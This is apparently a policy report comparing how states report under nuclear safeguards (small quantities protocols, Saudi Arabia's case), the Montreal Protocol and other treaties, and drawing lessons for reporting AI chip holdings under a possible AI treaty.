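The state must also send the design of each nuclear facility, so that inspectors know where the material will be and where to put cameras and seals. Inspectors make ad hoc visits (to check the first report, for example), routine visits to facilities, and special inspections if the state's information is not good enough. A tutorial by NTI, an American non-profit organisation, says they aim to verify that declarations are correct and complete. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, most states have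 also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations.

### What the small quantities protocol suspends

The original protocol, which the IAEA standardised in 1974, was open to states that had no nuclear material in a "facility", such as a reactor or fuel plant, and whose total stock stayed below the limits in paragraph 37 of the model safeguards agreement. These states could suspend most of the detailed provisions in the agreement's second part, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024).

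The limits include ten tonnes of natural uranium, twenty tonnes of thorium, and one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined. Uranium enriched to less than 20% counts towards that kilogram at a reduced weight:

counted weight = actual weight × 5 × (enrichment)²

At 4% enrichment, typical of power-station fuel, 125 kilograms of uranium count as one kilogram. Like the H100-equivalent, the formula lets one limit cover items of very different importance.

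| Duty | Full agreement | Original protocol | Revised protocol (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report on all nuclear material | Yes | Suspended | Yes |
| Report on each change in stock | Yes | Suspended | Suspended |
| Report on imports and exports | Yes | Yes, yearly | Yes, yearly |
| Notice of a new facility | On the decision to build | Six months before nuclear material enters | On the decision to build, which ends the exemption |
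| Routine inspections | Yes | Suspended | Suspended |
| Ad hoc and special inspections | Yes | Suspended | Yes |

The original protocol exempted states with little nuclear material from reporting how much they had and from inspections, so the IAEA had to take a state's word that it still qualified for the exemption. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents its member states, decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text.

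The revised protocol restores the first report and some inspections, and it denies the exemption to any state that has decided to build a facility. It still requires far less of states than the full agreement does. The first report takes some work even in a country with no nuclear industry, because officials have to find out which hospitals and industrial firms, if any, have equipment with depleted uranium in its shielding.

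### Twenty years of persuasion

The Board could not impose the new text, because each protocol is an agreement between the IAEA and one state. It could only stop offering the old version and invite states that already had it to accept the new one through an exchange of letters. In 2018 only three states with operative protocols amended them, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019). In April 2022, 26 of 96 states still had the old text, according to VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna. By 30 June 2025 the number had fallen to 13, while 86 states had the revised text, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025).

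The IAEA has since put more pressure on the remaining states. Its statement for 2024 was the first to give no safeguards conclusion for states with the old text, according to Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA 2026). These states no longer receive an annual finding that their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The new policy cannot explain most of the recent decline, because the number of states with the old text had already fallen to 15 by the end of 2024, and the statement came out the following year. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had been pressing governments to change for several years before that. In June 2026 the European Union was still urging some states to update their protocols (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*).

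Neglect probably explains many of the delays. Fiji and Sierra Leone amended their protocols in 2024, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines followed within months, nearly twenty years after the Board's decision. None of the three has a nuclear industry to protect. The old text required almost nothing of them, and keeping it had no formal consequences until the IAEA began to withhold conclusions. VCDNP seems to agree, warning governments that delay may be "unintentionally signalling a low priority for non-proliferation". It also argues that amending the protocol would help a state show that it has nothing to hide.

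A state with nuclear plans has a stronger reason to keep the old text, because it can build a facility without admitting inspectors until the fuel is about to arrive. Saudi Arabia was in this position for about six years.

### How Saudi Arabia outgrew its exemption

Saudi Arabia signed the original protocol in 2005, shortly before the Board revised it. In November 2018, Saudi Arabia announced that it had broken ground on its first reactor, a 100-kilowatt research reactor that would use low-enriched uranium and be ready by the end of 2019 (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). The decision to build would have ended the exemption under the revised text, but under the original, Saudi Arabia remained exempt from inspections as long as the reactor had no fuel and the country's stock of nuclear material stayed below the limits.

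Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Discuss Safeguards* argued that the programme was still at an early enough stage for the IAEA to safeguard it effectively under a small quantities protocol. A reactor without fuel can't produce plutonium, which supports this view. But VOA noted that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said for years that the kingdom will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. Such statements strengthen the case for early inspections.

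The IAEA had been in talks with the Saudi government for years before the energy minister announced in September 2023 that the kingdom would give up the protocol. The reactor was then close to completion, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. The minister said the kingdom was still setting up what it needed to implement the full agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia reiterates plans for nuclear energy*. Saudi Arabia formally made the request in July 2024, and the protocol ended later that year. The reactor had still not started in September 2024.

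The exemption therefore ended before the reactor had fuel, as the original rules intended. But it ended about six years after construction began, and until then the IAEA's right to inspect depended on when the government chose to act. Construction delays also helped by giving the kingdom more time to prepare. If the reactor had been ready at the end of 2019, the kingdom would have needed a working accounting system about five years earlier, before it had received any of the assistance described below.

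It is unclear whether Saudi Arabia was slow because it was unready or reluctant. The minister's remarks and the kingdom's need for IAEA assistance suggest that its administration was not ready. Money was not the obstacle, since Saudi Arabia has helped fund the same assistance for other countries. It could also have accepted the revised protocol's first report and occasional inspections at any time, with much less preparation than the full agreement required.

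Full safeguards have brought Saudi Arabia heavier duties. The IAEA holds that the country must file plans for every building at the reactor site and give inspectors access to all of them, according to a Washington Institute analysis. Iran has argued that states owe such information only under the Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has not accepted. A planned nuclear agreement with the United States would not require Saudi Arabia to accept the protocol, Murphy (2026) reported in November in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. The deal, which still needs approval from US lawmakers, would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Leaving the exemption has therefore given the IAEA good access to what Saudi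 Arabia declares, but much less power to look for anything undeclared.

### How small states perform under the revised text

Unlike the OPCW, the IAEA does not publish the dates on which states file their reports, so there is no public late-filing rate for small states. The nearest substitute is the list of states for which the agency can draw a safeguards conclusion. The IAEA reported that in 2024 it drew one for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and that the other 15 all had the original protocol. Every state with the revised text therefore received at least the basic finding that its declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. This suggests that the lighter duties give the agency enough information to reach a conclusion. It is weak evidence about punctuality, since a state could report months late and still receive the finding.

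The IAEA's *Progress brief* on the COMPASS assistance programme is less encouraging about national authorities in general. It reports that many states have limited legal frameworks, too little technical expertise and insufficient resources, and that some authorities lack the power or the tools to oversee their own accounting systems. It does not give the number of these states that have small quantities protocols.

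### What COMPASS achieved

The IAEA launched COMPASS in 2020 because its ordinary training courses were not enough for many states. The COMPASS pilot ran from September 2020 to March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The programme provided help with laws, training, computer systems and equipment. All seven states adopted new laws, regulations or procedures, and the IAEA reports that their technical capabilities improved. A Malaysian official told the IAEA that the programme was a "game changer" and had helped to find gaps, review regulations and improve staff training.

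A second cycle began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. For each country, the IAEA and national officials identify needs in six areas, including law, accounting, trade controls and recruitment. They then agree a work plan with deadlines and indicators, and the agency finds up to three experienced countries to help. In the first year, this produced 16 activities, such as a review of Ghana's nuclear law and a mock inspection at a Bangladeshi power plant. The preparation is slow. The IAEA did not complete its assessment of Bolivia's needs until March 2025, more than a year after the cycle started. Bolivia had given up its small quantities protocol in 2024, so it took on the full duties before the assessment was complete.

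The cycle has finished, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The published results describe new laws and completed activities but don't compare the participants' reports from before and after the programme. The IAEA has promised a final report and a long-term evaluation, which could provide that comparison.

COMPASS is also small. It has reached eleven countries in six years and depends mainly on voluntary contributions. Several participants have nuclear power plants or are building them, so the programme has focused partly on states with growing duties rather than those with the smallest administrations. This is a reasonable use of limited money, because a state about to lose an exemption needs a working authority by a particular date. An AI treaty body with a similar budget could not give this much attention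 to every state with a few chips.

### Rules for exempting states with few chips

The IAEA's experience suggests that a tiered AI treaty should base any exemption on how much compute a state has, measured in a common unit, rather than on its wealth or size. The same safeguards protocol suited both rich Saudi Arabia and poor Sierra Leone while neither had a reactor. An exemption threshold set in H100-equivalents would work in much the same way.

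Exempt states have to report something, because otherwise nobody can tell which of them still qualify for the exemption. A rule modelled on the revised protocol would require an exempt state to submit one full inventory of its chips and a yearly total of imports and exports, and to admit inspectors if doubts arose. The state would not have to update a register every 90 days. A state with no chips would report that it had none.

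Full duties should start when a state decides to exceed the limit, not after it has done so. The treaty should also let its members change the terms of an exemption for everyone at once, or make each exemption expire unless the state renews it. Otherwise, a mistake in the first version could last as long as the original protocol has.

The IAEA also distinguishes among states that owe the full duties. For many of those with an Additional Protocol, it estimates how long the state would need to acquire material for a weapon, and it inspects more often if the estimate is two years or less. An AI treaty body could similarly consider how quickly a state could assemble a large cluster, given its electricity supply and data centres.

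Speed is also the main reason the nuclear rules would not transfer directly. A reactor takes years to build, which gives the IAEA time to notice it and the government time to train its staff. A country with a suitable building and enough electricity can buy and install a large set of AI chips within months, and adding a third eight-chip server to a university basement may take a day. The original protocol's six-month notice period could be longer than the whole project. For chips, the trigger would have to be the order or the planned shipment. Scher and colleagues' draft already requires 14 days' notice of every transfer, which would warn the treaty body in time but leave a small administration only two weeks to prepare for full reporting.

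A state can also remove chips as quickly as it acquired them. IAEA inspectors can find traces of undeclared nuclear material in environmental samples, but servers leave no comparable residue. If a state exceeded its limit for three months and then sold the chips, an inspector who came later would have to rely on sales, customs and electricity records to discover the breach.

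## Ozone reporting under the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It has 198 parties, including every UN member and the European Union, and they report more completely than the members of the chemical, biological or climate treaties. For more than thirty years, richer members have paid for a permanent ozone office in almost every developing country. The treaty is therefore the best available test of whether funding leads countries to report.

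### What countries report

Article 7 of the treaty requires each party to state how much of each listed chemical it produced, imported and exported during the year. It must give separate figures for amounts that it destroyed and amounts that factories used as feedstock, the raw material for other products. The deadline is 30 September of the following year. The basic calculation of a country's consumption is short:

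consumption = production + imports − exports

The protocol's definition of production excludes what a country destroyed or used as feedstock. The protocol also weights each chemical by how much it harms the ozone layer or warms the climate, so one limit can cover several chemicals. Most current reporting concerns two families of refrigerant, HCFCs and HFCs. HCFCs damage the ozone layer, and countries are close to ending their use. HFCs, which replaced them, do not damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, so countries agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to reduce them.

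Few countries make or export these chemicals. For 2024, 52 parties reported exports and 167 reported imports, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). If a country neither produces nor exports the chemicals, its consumption equals its imports, so its officials only have to count shipments. The treaty makes this easier by requiring import licenses. An importer applies for a permit, the ozone office usually grants it within an annual quota, and customs officers check the cargo against the permit. Most of the data for the annual report comes from these permits and customs entries. A country that buys all its AI chips abroad could count them in much the same way.

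Officials still make mistakes, especially with HFCs, which traders often sell as mixtures. Zambia counted some mixtures and then counted their ingredients again. It corrected its 2024 figures using import records from its revenue authority, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026). Uganda cut its figure for the same year from about 94,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 36,000. After the 2025 review, cases were still open for eight countries that seemed to have exceeded their 2024 limits. Five of them turned out to have reported wrong figures and to be within the limits. These errors came to light because they made countries appear to have broken a rule. An error that made consumption look too low would probably have gone unnoticed.

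Every party must report, even if it has nothing to declare, and it must enter the zeros. Eight parties left cells blank in their 2024 forms. The secretariat asked each what the blanks meant, and all eight confirmed that they meant zero.

### How many report

Reporting was much less complete in the early 1990s, when many developing countries had no office to collect the data. Countries have since filled every gap from 1986 to 2023, so the secretariat's current record does not show how complete reporting was at the time. It does show how many recent reports arrived on time.

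| Year of data | Parties due to report | Reported by 30 June | Reported by the 30 September deadline | Share on time | Reported by late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 197 | 130 | 180 | 91% | 197 |
| 2017 | 197 | 133 | 190 | 96% | 197 |
| 2018 | 197 | 127 | 170 | 86% | 197 |
| 2019 | 198 | 109 | 176 | 89% | 198 |
| 2020 | 198 | 117 | 181 | 91% | 198 |
| 2021 | 198 | 118 | 176 | 89% | 198 |
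| 2022 | 198 | 109 | 175 | 88% | 198 |
| 2023 | 198 | 81 | 163 | 82% | 198 |
| 2024 | 198 | 74 | 170 | 86% | 197 |

These percentages are shares of all parties, including any that never reported, so they are a stricter measure than the OPCW's on-time rate. Most late reports are only slightly late. By the deadline, 170 parties had reported their 2024 data, and 194 had done so by the end of the following month, according to a decision that the Ozone Secretariat published.

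The treaty encourages countries to report by 30 June, and far fewer now do so than in 2017. HFCs probably contributed to the drop, because they added new chemicals and many mixtures to the forms. For 2025, the number of countries reporting by that date recovered to 95.

Developing countries report their ozone data about as promptly as developed ones. By late August 2026, a month before the deadline, 103 of the 147 parties that the treaty classes as developing (70%) had sent their 2025 data, compared with 33 of the other 51 (65%). The 47 poor or small-island states that had sent no climate transparency report under the Paris Agreement by July 2026 had all sent ozone data for both 2023 and 2024.

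### What the ozone grants pay for

Members set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to cover the treaty's extra costs for developing countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that it has approved about $4.5 billion for 144 countries. Most of this money has not gone to reporting. *International Environment*, a US government report on the fund's early years, found that over 80% of the first $570 million went to investment projects, which helped businesses stop making or using ozone-depleting chemicals.

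The ozone offices depend on a much smaller programme called institutional strengthening. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP, 2026) reports that the programme has received about $210 million since June 1992, or 5% of the fund's approvals. Each grant now lasts three years instead of two, and the minimum is $60,000 a year. TEAP expects the programme to need $44.9 million for 2027 to 2029, including most agencies' fees. That is an average of roughly $104,000 a year for each of the 144 countries, though the larger ones receive more.

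Climate transparency grants are larger than those for ozone offices, but most pay for only one report. An ozone office can renew its grant and keep its staff, so the person who prepares this year's figures may well have prepared last year's. The protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) credits the offices with providing continuity. TEAP is part of the treaty system, not an independent evaluator, but its explanation is consistent with governments' complaints about short-term funding under the Paris Agreement.

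The UN Environment Programme also helps ozone officers through support teams in each of five regional offices. The teams organise networks in which officers from neighbouring countries meet regularly, so new officers can learn from people who do the same job. TEAP estimates that this programme will cost $39.4 million for 2027 to 2029. Together, the national ozone offices and the regional teams would cost about $28 million a year.

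The fund also ties payment to results, requiring independent verification and penalising countries that miss agreed targets, according to its anniversary booklet (Multilateral Fund, 2014). A government that wants its next instalment therefore has a reason to keep accurate figures.

TEAP had estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). But in November 2026 members agreed on only $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reported. By TEAP's estimate, the ozone offices would need about 6% of the agreed amount.

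### What happens when a report does not come

When a country fails to report its data, the secretariat first reminds it. If the data are still missing, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments that examines possible breaches and makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all parties. The parties can then declare the country in non-compliance and urge it to report.

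In November 2025 the meeting did this to Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe, which had not sent their 2024 data by the end of October. All but Armenia reported within months, and their figures were within the limits. (Iceland, a rich country, had also stopped sending biological weapons reports.) In July 2026 the committee asked Armenia to report by 15 September, and the secretariat promised another reminder nearer the date. Armenia had still not reported by late August.

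A country that exceeds its limits has to explain why and, if the excess was real, submit a plan with dated targets. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which used too much HFC in 2024, first proposed to return to its limit by 2035. The other parties considered this far too slow, so it submitted a new plan, with help from the UN Environment Programme, that set a target of 2027. It had meanwhile restricted imports so tightly that businesses struggled to service cooling equipment, and it raised the quota again in 2026. Tajikistan had still not produced the plan the parties asked for by March 2026.

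The parties can go further by cautioning a country and then suspending some of its rights under the treaty. They suspended a country's rights for the first time in November 2025, when they barred trade in HCFCs with North Korea, which had exceeded its agreed limits in 2021 and 2023 and the treaty's own limit in 2024. They have never suspended a country's rights for failing to report. The usual response to a missing report is a letter, a public decision and an offer of help, which seems to be enough for most countries.

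### Whether the money produced the reports

North Korea kept sending annual data through 2024 even though UN sanctions had stopped its institutional strengthening grants. The data included figures that showed it was breaking its limits. It told the secretariat that it could not reduce its use of HCFCs without technical and financial help. North Korea is a very unusual country, so its case proves little, and its officials may have learned how to report while the grants lasted. But the case suggests that money may matter more for giving up the chemicals than for continuing to report them.

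The fund raised the grants by 38% for renewals from about 2023, and the share of parties reporting on time did not improve. This does not settle whether the grants help countries report on time, because the HFC duties were growing during the same period and the totals include developed countries, which receive no grants.

A rival explanation is that the treaty restricts trade in the listed chemicals between members and non-members. This gave countries that needed imported refrigerants a strong reason to join, and it helps explain why every country is now a member. It explains less about why members report, because a member that sends its data late can go on trading.

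The size of the duty probably matters more than funding. For ozone reports, most countries have to count imports of a limited set of chemicals, and a licensing system provides much of the data. A climate report covers most of the economy. Many of the same governments have received larger grants for climate reports and produced fewer of them, which would be hard to explain if money were the main cause of reporting.

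Substitutes may also have made honest reporting easier, because a country that can switch to another refrigerant gives up little by admitting how much of the old one it uses. AI chips have no equivalent substitute, and a government that considers them vital to its economy or armed forces would have more to lose from an honest declaration.

The most plausible explanation is that the grants gave poor countries someone to do the reporting, and that the work was small enough for that person to finish. A similar grant would probably achieve less under a treaty with heavier reporting duties. The ozone record also cannot show how much of the effect was due to the grants and how much to the committee, which follows up every missing report.

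### Emissions that nobody reported

Complete reporting did not prevent a large breach involving CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used widely to make insulating foam. The treaty required countries to end almost all production by 2010, and national reports put it close to zero from 2006. Scientists can check such reports because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and breaks down at a known rate:

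emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount that broke down

Suppose, in round figures, that the air holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and that 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, people must have released 60,000 tonnes that year. Scientists expected some emissions because old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but they expected those emissions to decline.

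In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-depleting chemical, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Changes in the upper atmosphere could have accounted for up to half of the apparent rise, but the evidence pointed to new, unreported production. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Global emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

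China had reported for each of those years. Its reports may have been an honest total of what its national officials knew about, since illegal producers do not apply for licences. Exposing the factories took a measurement that did not depend on any government's figures. More training for the ozone office would not necessarily have exposed them. For undeclared AI chips, the nearest equivalent to that measurement would be the chip makers' own records.

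A similar problem remains with HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories produce as a byproduct of making one of the HCFCs. The emissions that scientists infer from atmospheric measurements still do not match those that countries report. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

Analysts can also find inconsistencies in the reports themselves. The *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, points out that developing countries have reported producing more HCFCs than they consumed in every year since 2014. The excess totals 19,976 tonnes, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, which is more than these countries' latest annual consumption of 12,857 tonnes. Exports to developed countries, stockpiles and unreported imports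 could each explain some of it.

Scientists could locate the CFC-11 source partly because stations in South Korea and Japan were close enough to detect its emissions. According to TEAP, no stations monitor most of Africa, any of South America, or large parts of Asia and Eastern Europe. Setting up a station that takes frequent measurements and running it for five years would cost about $1.4 million to $2.5 million. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects, but in November the parties could not agree on operating arrangements for countries that might host stations.

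## Why some states report and others do not

The five treaties require different reports from different groups of states, and their secretariats count the results differently. The table compares the records and gives the denominator for every rate.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Climate | Nuclear (revised small quantities protocol) | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Members with declarable activity; nil returns are voluntary | Every member | Every party, but 75 poor or small-island states choose when | States with little or no nuclear material | Every party, even if all its figures are zero |
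| How often | Yearly | Yearly | Every two years | One full report, then yearly imports and exports | Yearly |
| Legal force | Binding | Political commitment | Binding, with discretion for the 75 | Binding | Binding |
| Share submitted | 101 of 193 members (52%) for 2024, including nil returns | 108 of 189 members (57%) by September 2025 | By July 2026, 105 of 119 with a firm deadline (88%) and 28 of 75 with discretion (37%) | No public figure | 197 of 198 parties for 2024 (over 99%) |
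| Share on time | 76 of 193 members (39%), including nil returns | 67 of 189 members (35%) | 72 of 120 with a firm deadline (60%) and 13 of 75 with discretion (17%) | No public figure | 170 of 198 parties (86%) |
| Money or other help per state | Training, software and legal advice | Training, a guide and an online platform | About $600,000 per report for developing countries | Training, plus a larger programme that has reached 11 countries | At least $60,000 a year for developing countries |
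| Who checks | Secretariat and inspectors | Nobody | Outside experts, then other governments | IAEA inspectors | Secretariat and a committee of governments |

The OPCW put its on-time rate for chemical declarations at 83%, which is a share of the states that had declared chemical activities by the end of May. The 57% rate for biological reports is a share of the whole membership and includes late reports. Because the two rates measure different things, the gap between them is weak evidence that a binding treaty with a large secretariat does much better than a political promise.

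The gap nearly disappears when both rates are calculated as a share of all members. For chemicals, 52% filed something and 39% filed on time, compared with 57% and 35% for biology. This comparison is still not quite fair, because many members owe no chemical declaration. A true compliance rate would count only states with something to declare, and nobody knows how many there are. The ozone treaty avoids this problem because every party must report.

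### Management or enforcement

Scholars of international law and politics have two main explanations for why states fail to keep their agreements. One comes from Chayes and Chayes (1993), who assume in *On Compliance* that states generally intend to comply. They admit that nobody can prove this assumption or its opposite with statistics, but they give reasons to find it plausible. Officials tend to follow an established rule because reconsidering it each time would use up scarce staff time. Negotiators have already shaped the treaty to suit their governments, and governments feel some obligation to obey the law. Deliberate violations happen, but they think most failures come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes.

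Chayes and Chayes write that states fail to file reports because the task has a low priority at home or the bureaucracy cannot manage it. They add that other members tolerate the lapse unless the report is central to the bargain, in which case those members work to obtain it. Four years after governments signed the ozone treaty, only about half of the members had fully reported their use of CFCs. The parties appointed a group of experts, who found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help. Chayes and Chayes therefore favour assistance, clearer rules and persistent questioning over sanctions. Questioning also helps to expose bad faith, because a government that has received help with each difficulty it mentions eventually has no excuse left for not reporting.

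Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance with treaties is usually good and punishment is rare, but doubt this shows that punishment is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds that an orchestra makes no more mistakes after losing three-quarters of its rehearsals. The orchestra may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and seldom negotiate treaties they expect to break. Good compliance may therefore mean only that most treaties are shallow. Downs and colleagues measure depth by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

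In their model, a deeper treaty offers more to a state that cheats, so it needs a heavier punishment. The threat works if

one-time gain from cheating ≤ L × (d + d² + … + d^T)

where L is the cheater's loss in each period of punishment, T is the number of periods, and d is the present value of one unit of benefit a period later. With d at 0.95, the value Downs and colleagues use, two periods of punishment cost the cheater 1.85 times L and permanent punishment costs 19 times L. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

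A reporting duty can burden a government by requiring work it would not otherwise do or by revealing something it would rather hide. Assistance can reduce the first burden but not the second. A chip register would mainly mean extra work for a state with one university cluster, but for a military power the main burden would be disclosure. The two theories could therefore each be right about different members of the same treaty.

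Researchers disagree about what to conclude from the ozone treaty. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the original protocol mostly formalized cuts that countries were already willing to make, in which case they had little to lose by reporting honestly. The parties have since tightened the limits considerably and reporting has remained almost complete, which is hard to explain if countries reported mainly because the treaty required little of them. But the treaty also restricts trade with non-members and allows the parties to suspend a member's rights, so it is not an example of deep cooperation without enforcement.

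Both sides also cite the control of oil pollution from tankers as evidence. For more than twenty years, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where nobody could easily measure it, and captains often ignored the limits. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port authorities could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The explanations are compatible, since the penalty was practical because the equipment was easy to see. Under an AI treaty, chips in a declared data centre would be relatively easy to check, as the tanks were, but an unreported training run would be harder to detect, more like a discharge at sea.

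### Statistical studies of reporting

Researchers have tested these explanations on human rights and trade treaties, which have produced enough reports for statistical analysis. Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, collected every report under the UN Convention against Torture. Members must submit a first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. By January 2012, the committee that reads them had received 313 of the 506 reports due (62%). Only 19 had arrived on time (4% of those due), and another 65 were more than five years late.

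Creamer and Simmons compared the members' yearly reporting records with their resources, institutions, politics and neighbours. States were more likely to report if they had greater institutional capacity, a stronger commitment to human rights, and neighbours that reported. New democracies reported less often than stable governments but were franker about their failings. One of the study's main signs of capacity was a national human rights institution, an independent public body that monitors rights. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge that such a body may also be a sign of commitment, because a government has to want one. The study therefore supports both capacity and will as causes, without fully separating them.

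Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must notify each other of many trade policies. South Centre's *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO* (2019) points out that no member, including the United States, the EU and Japan, has met all these duties. The least developed countries are furthest behind. Karlas and Parízek (2019), in *Supply of Policy Information in the World Trade Organization*, analysed the one-time and regular notifications due from 1995 to 2014. Some members made over 80% of theirs and others under 20%. Administrative capacity and membership in other international organisations helped explain the difference, and larger economies complied much more. Size is an ambiguous measure of capacity, though, because a large economy has both more officials to write notifications and more trading partners who will complain if they do not arrive.

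WTO members have argued about whether to penalise missing notifications. *WTO Reform*, from the Indian research institute ICRIER, opposes penalties on the grounds that complicated forms and scarce resources cause more failures than wilful neglect does. *Shining Light on Regulatory Policies* (Davis and Li, 2023) offers evidence for the other side. It uses 78,683 notices of new regulations from 135 countries to study "third parties", countries that join a trade dispute between others. It compares the change in their notices after a dispute with the change among similar countries that stayed out. Third parties to disputes over technical standards filed 28.5% to 58.8% more notices on that subject, and the increase for food safety and animal and plant health was 31.4% to 59.5%.

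These are large effects for countries that were not the defendants, and they suggest that seeing rules enforced makes governments report more. But Davis and Li also expect third parties to learn the rules by following the case, so some of the effect may come from learning rather than enforcement. The notices are also occasional announcements of new regulations, so a state can file more of them. A similar increase is not possible for an annual return, which a state either files or does not.

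Research on the older climate reports is less encouraging. *Are Parties complying with UNFCCC transparency requirements?* (2022), which scores countries on how well they follow the reporting rules, found wide variation and no clear general improvement since 2014. Climate Strategies' *Transparency Adherence Indices* raises the possibility that governments with more ambitious climate policies are more willing to be open about them. If so, some states that report well would do so under almost any rules.

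### Seven possible causes

Judging from the five treaties, seven features could make reporting more likely: a duty that depends on what a state possesses, data that already exist, legal power to collect the rest, a permanent office, funding, consequences for not reporting, and people who read the reports. Five treaties are too few to isolate the effect of each one, particularly because the ozone treaty has most of them. Comparisons within a treaty, or of the same government under two treaties, are more informative.

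Reporting takes less work when the duty depends on what a state possesses. Seychelles and Mauritius each had to file only one entry on chemicals, and both filed on time. But reporting rates can be high without an exemption, since the ozone treaty exempts no state and receives nearly every report. An exemption can also remove the information needed to justify it, as happened under the original small quantities protocol.

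Whether a state already has the data seems to matter more. Ozone officers can take most of their figures from import licences, whereas data gaps were the most common problem in climate inventories. The main evidence against this explanation is that 70% of the chemical transfers large enough to declare showed a discrepancy in 2023, even though exporters and importers both have customs records of shipments. Belgium and Singapore also reported late despite having good records.

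A lack of legal power delayed the first American declaration of commercial chemical plants, but Kenya and Libya met the 2025 deadline without having reported any implementing law. Legal power probably matters more for making a declaration complete than for making it on time.

A state needs an office to write the report, but having one explains little about chemical declarations, because 192 of the 193 members have one. States differ in whether the same staff stay, and the ozone grants support this continuity better than most climate grants do. The evidence that money improves reporting is mixed. Eight countries had climate grants and still missed the deadline, North Korea kept sending ozone data after its grants stopped, and Kuwait, which is rich enough not to need a grant, filed its 2024 chemical declaration almost a year late.

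Some evidence that consequences make states report comes from the climate compliance committee. Missing reports fell faster among the states it wrote to than among those it did not, though the two groups differ in other ways. The biological weapons treaty suggests that consequences are not the whole explanation, because more than half of its members send reports even though nothing happens to those that don't. Pressure may also get a state to file a report without making the report honest. Members of the chemical weapons treaty suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but the search for its hidden weapons became productive only after the government fell.

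Readership is the least certain reason why some states report and others do not. Most contact points rarely or never look at other countries' biological reports, yet the number of reports reached a record in 2024. A lack of readers may harm the quality of reports more than their number. Reports can also have domestic readers. Creamer and Simmons find in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* that reports on torture can reduce abuse by giving people inside the country information they can use to press for change. Most biological reports cannot work this way because governments keep them from the public.

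The most useful comparison involves the 47 poor or small-island states that had sent ozone data but no climate report. A general inability to deal with treaties cannot explain the difference. The ozone report is shorter and comes with a firm deadline, a continuing grant and a committee that follows up. The comparison shows that treaty design matters a great deal, but not which part of it matters most.

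### What applies to AI chips

Small administrations can complete a short, regular count when the figures pass through customs and someone has the ongoing job of collecting them. Of the findings from other treaties, this one applies best to AI, where a yearly total of imported chips would be such a count. A list of every chip's location and connections would depend much more on information from owners, so states' experience of reporting on biological laboratories and climate data is a better guide to it than their ozone reporting.

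All five chosen cases are treaties that governments concluded and then kept for years, so the sample leaves out negotiations that failed over reporting. Downs and colleagues' objection to compliance statistics therefore applies here too. An AI treaty strict enough to limit what the leading powers build would require more change from those powers than most treaties with good records do. It could also require a lot of a small state if a foreign company offered to pay well for an undeclared data centre.

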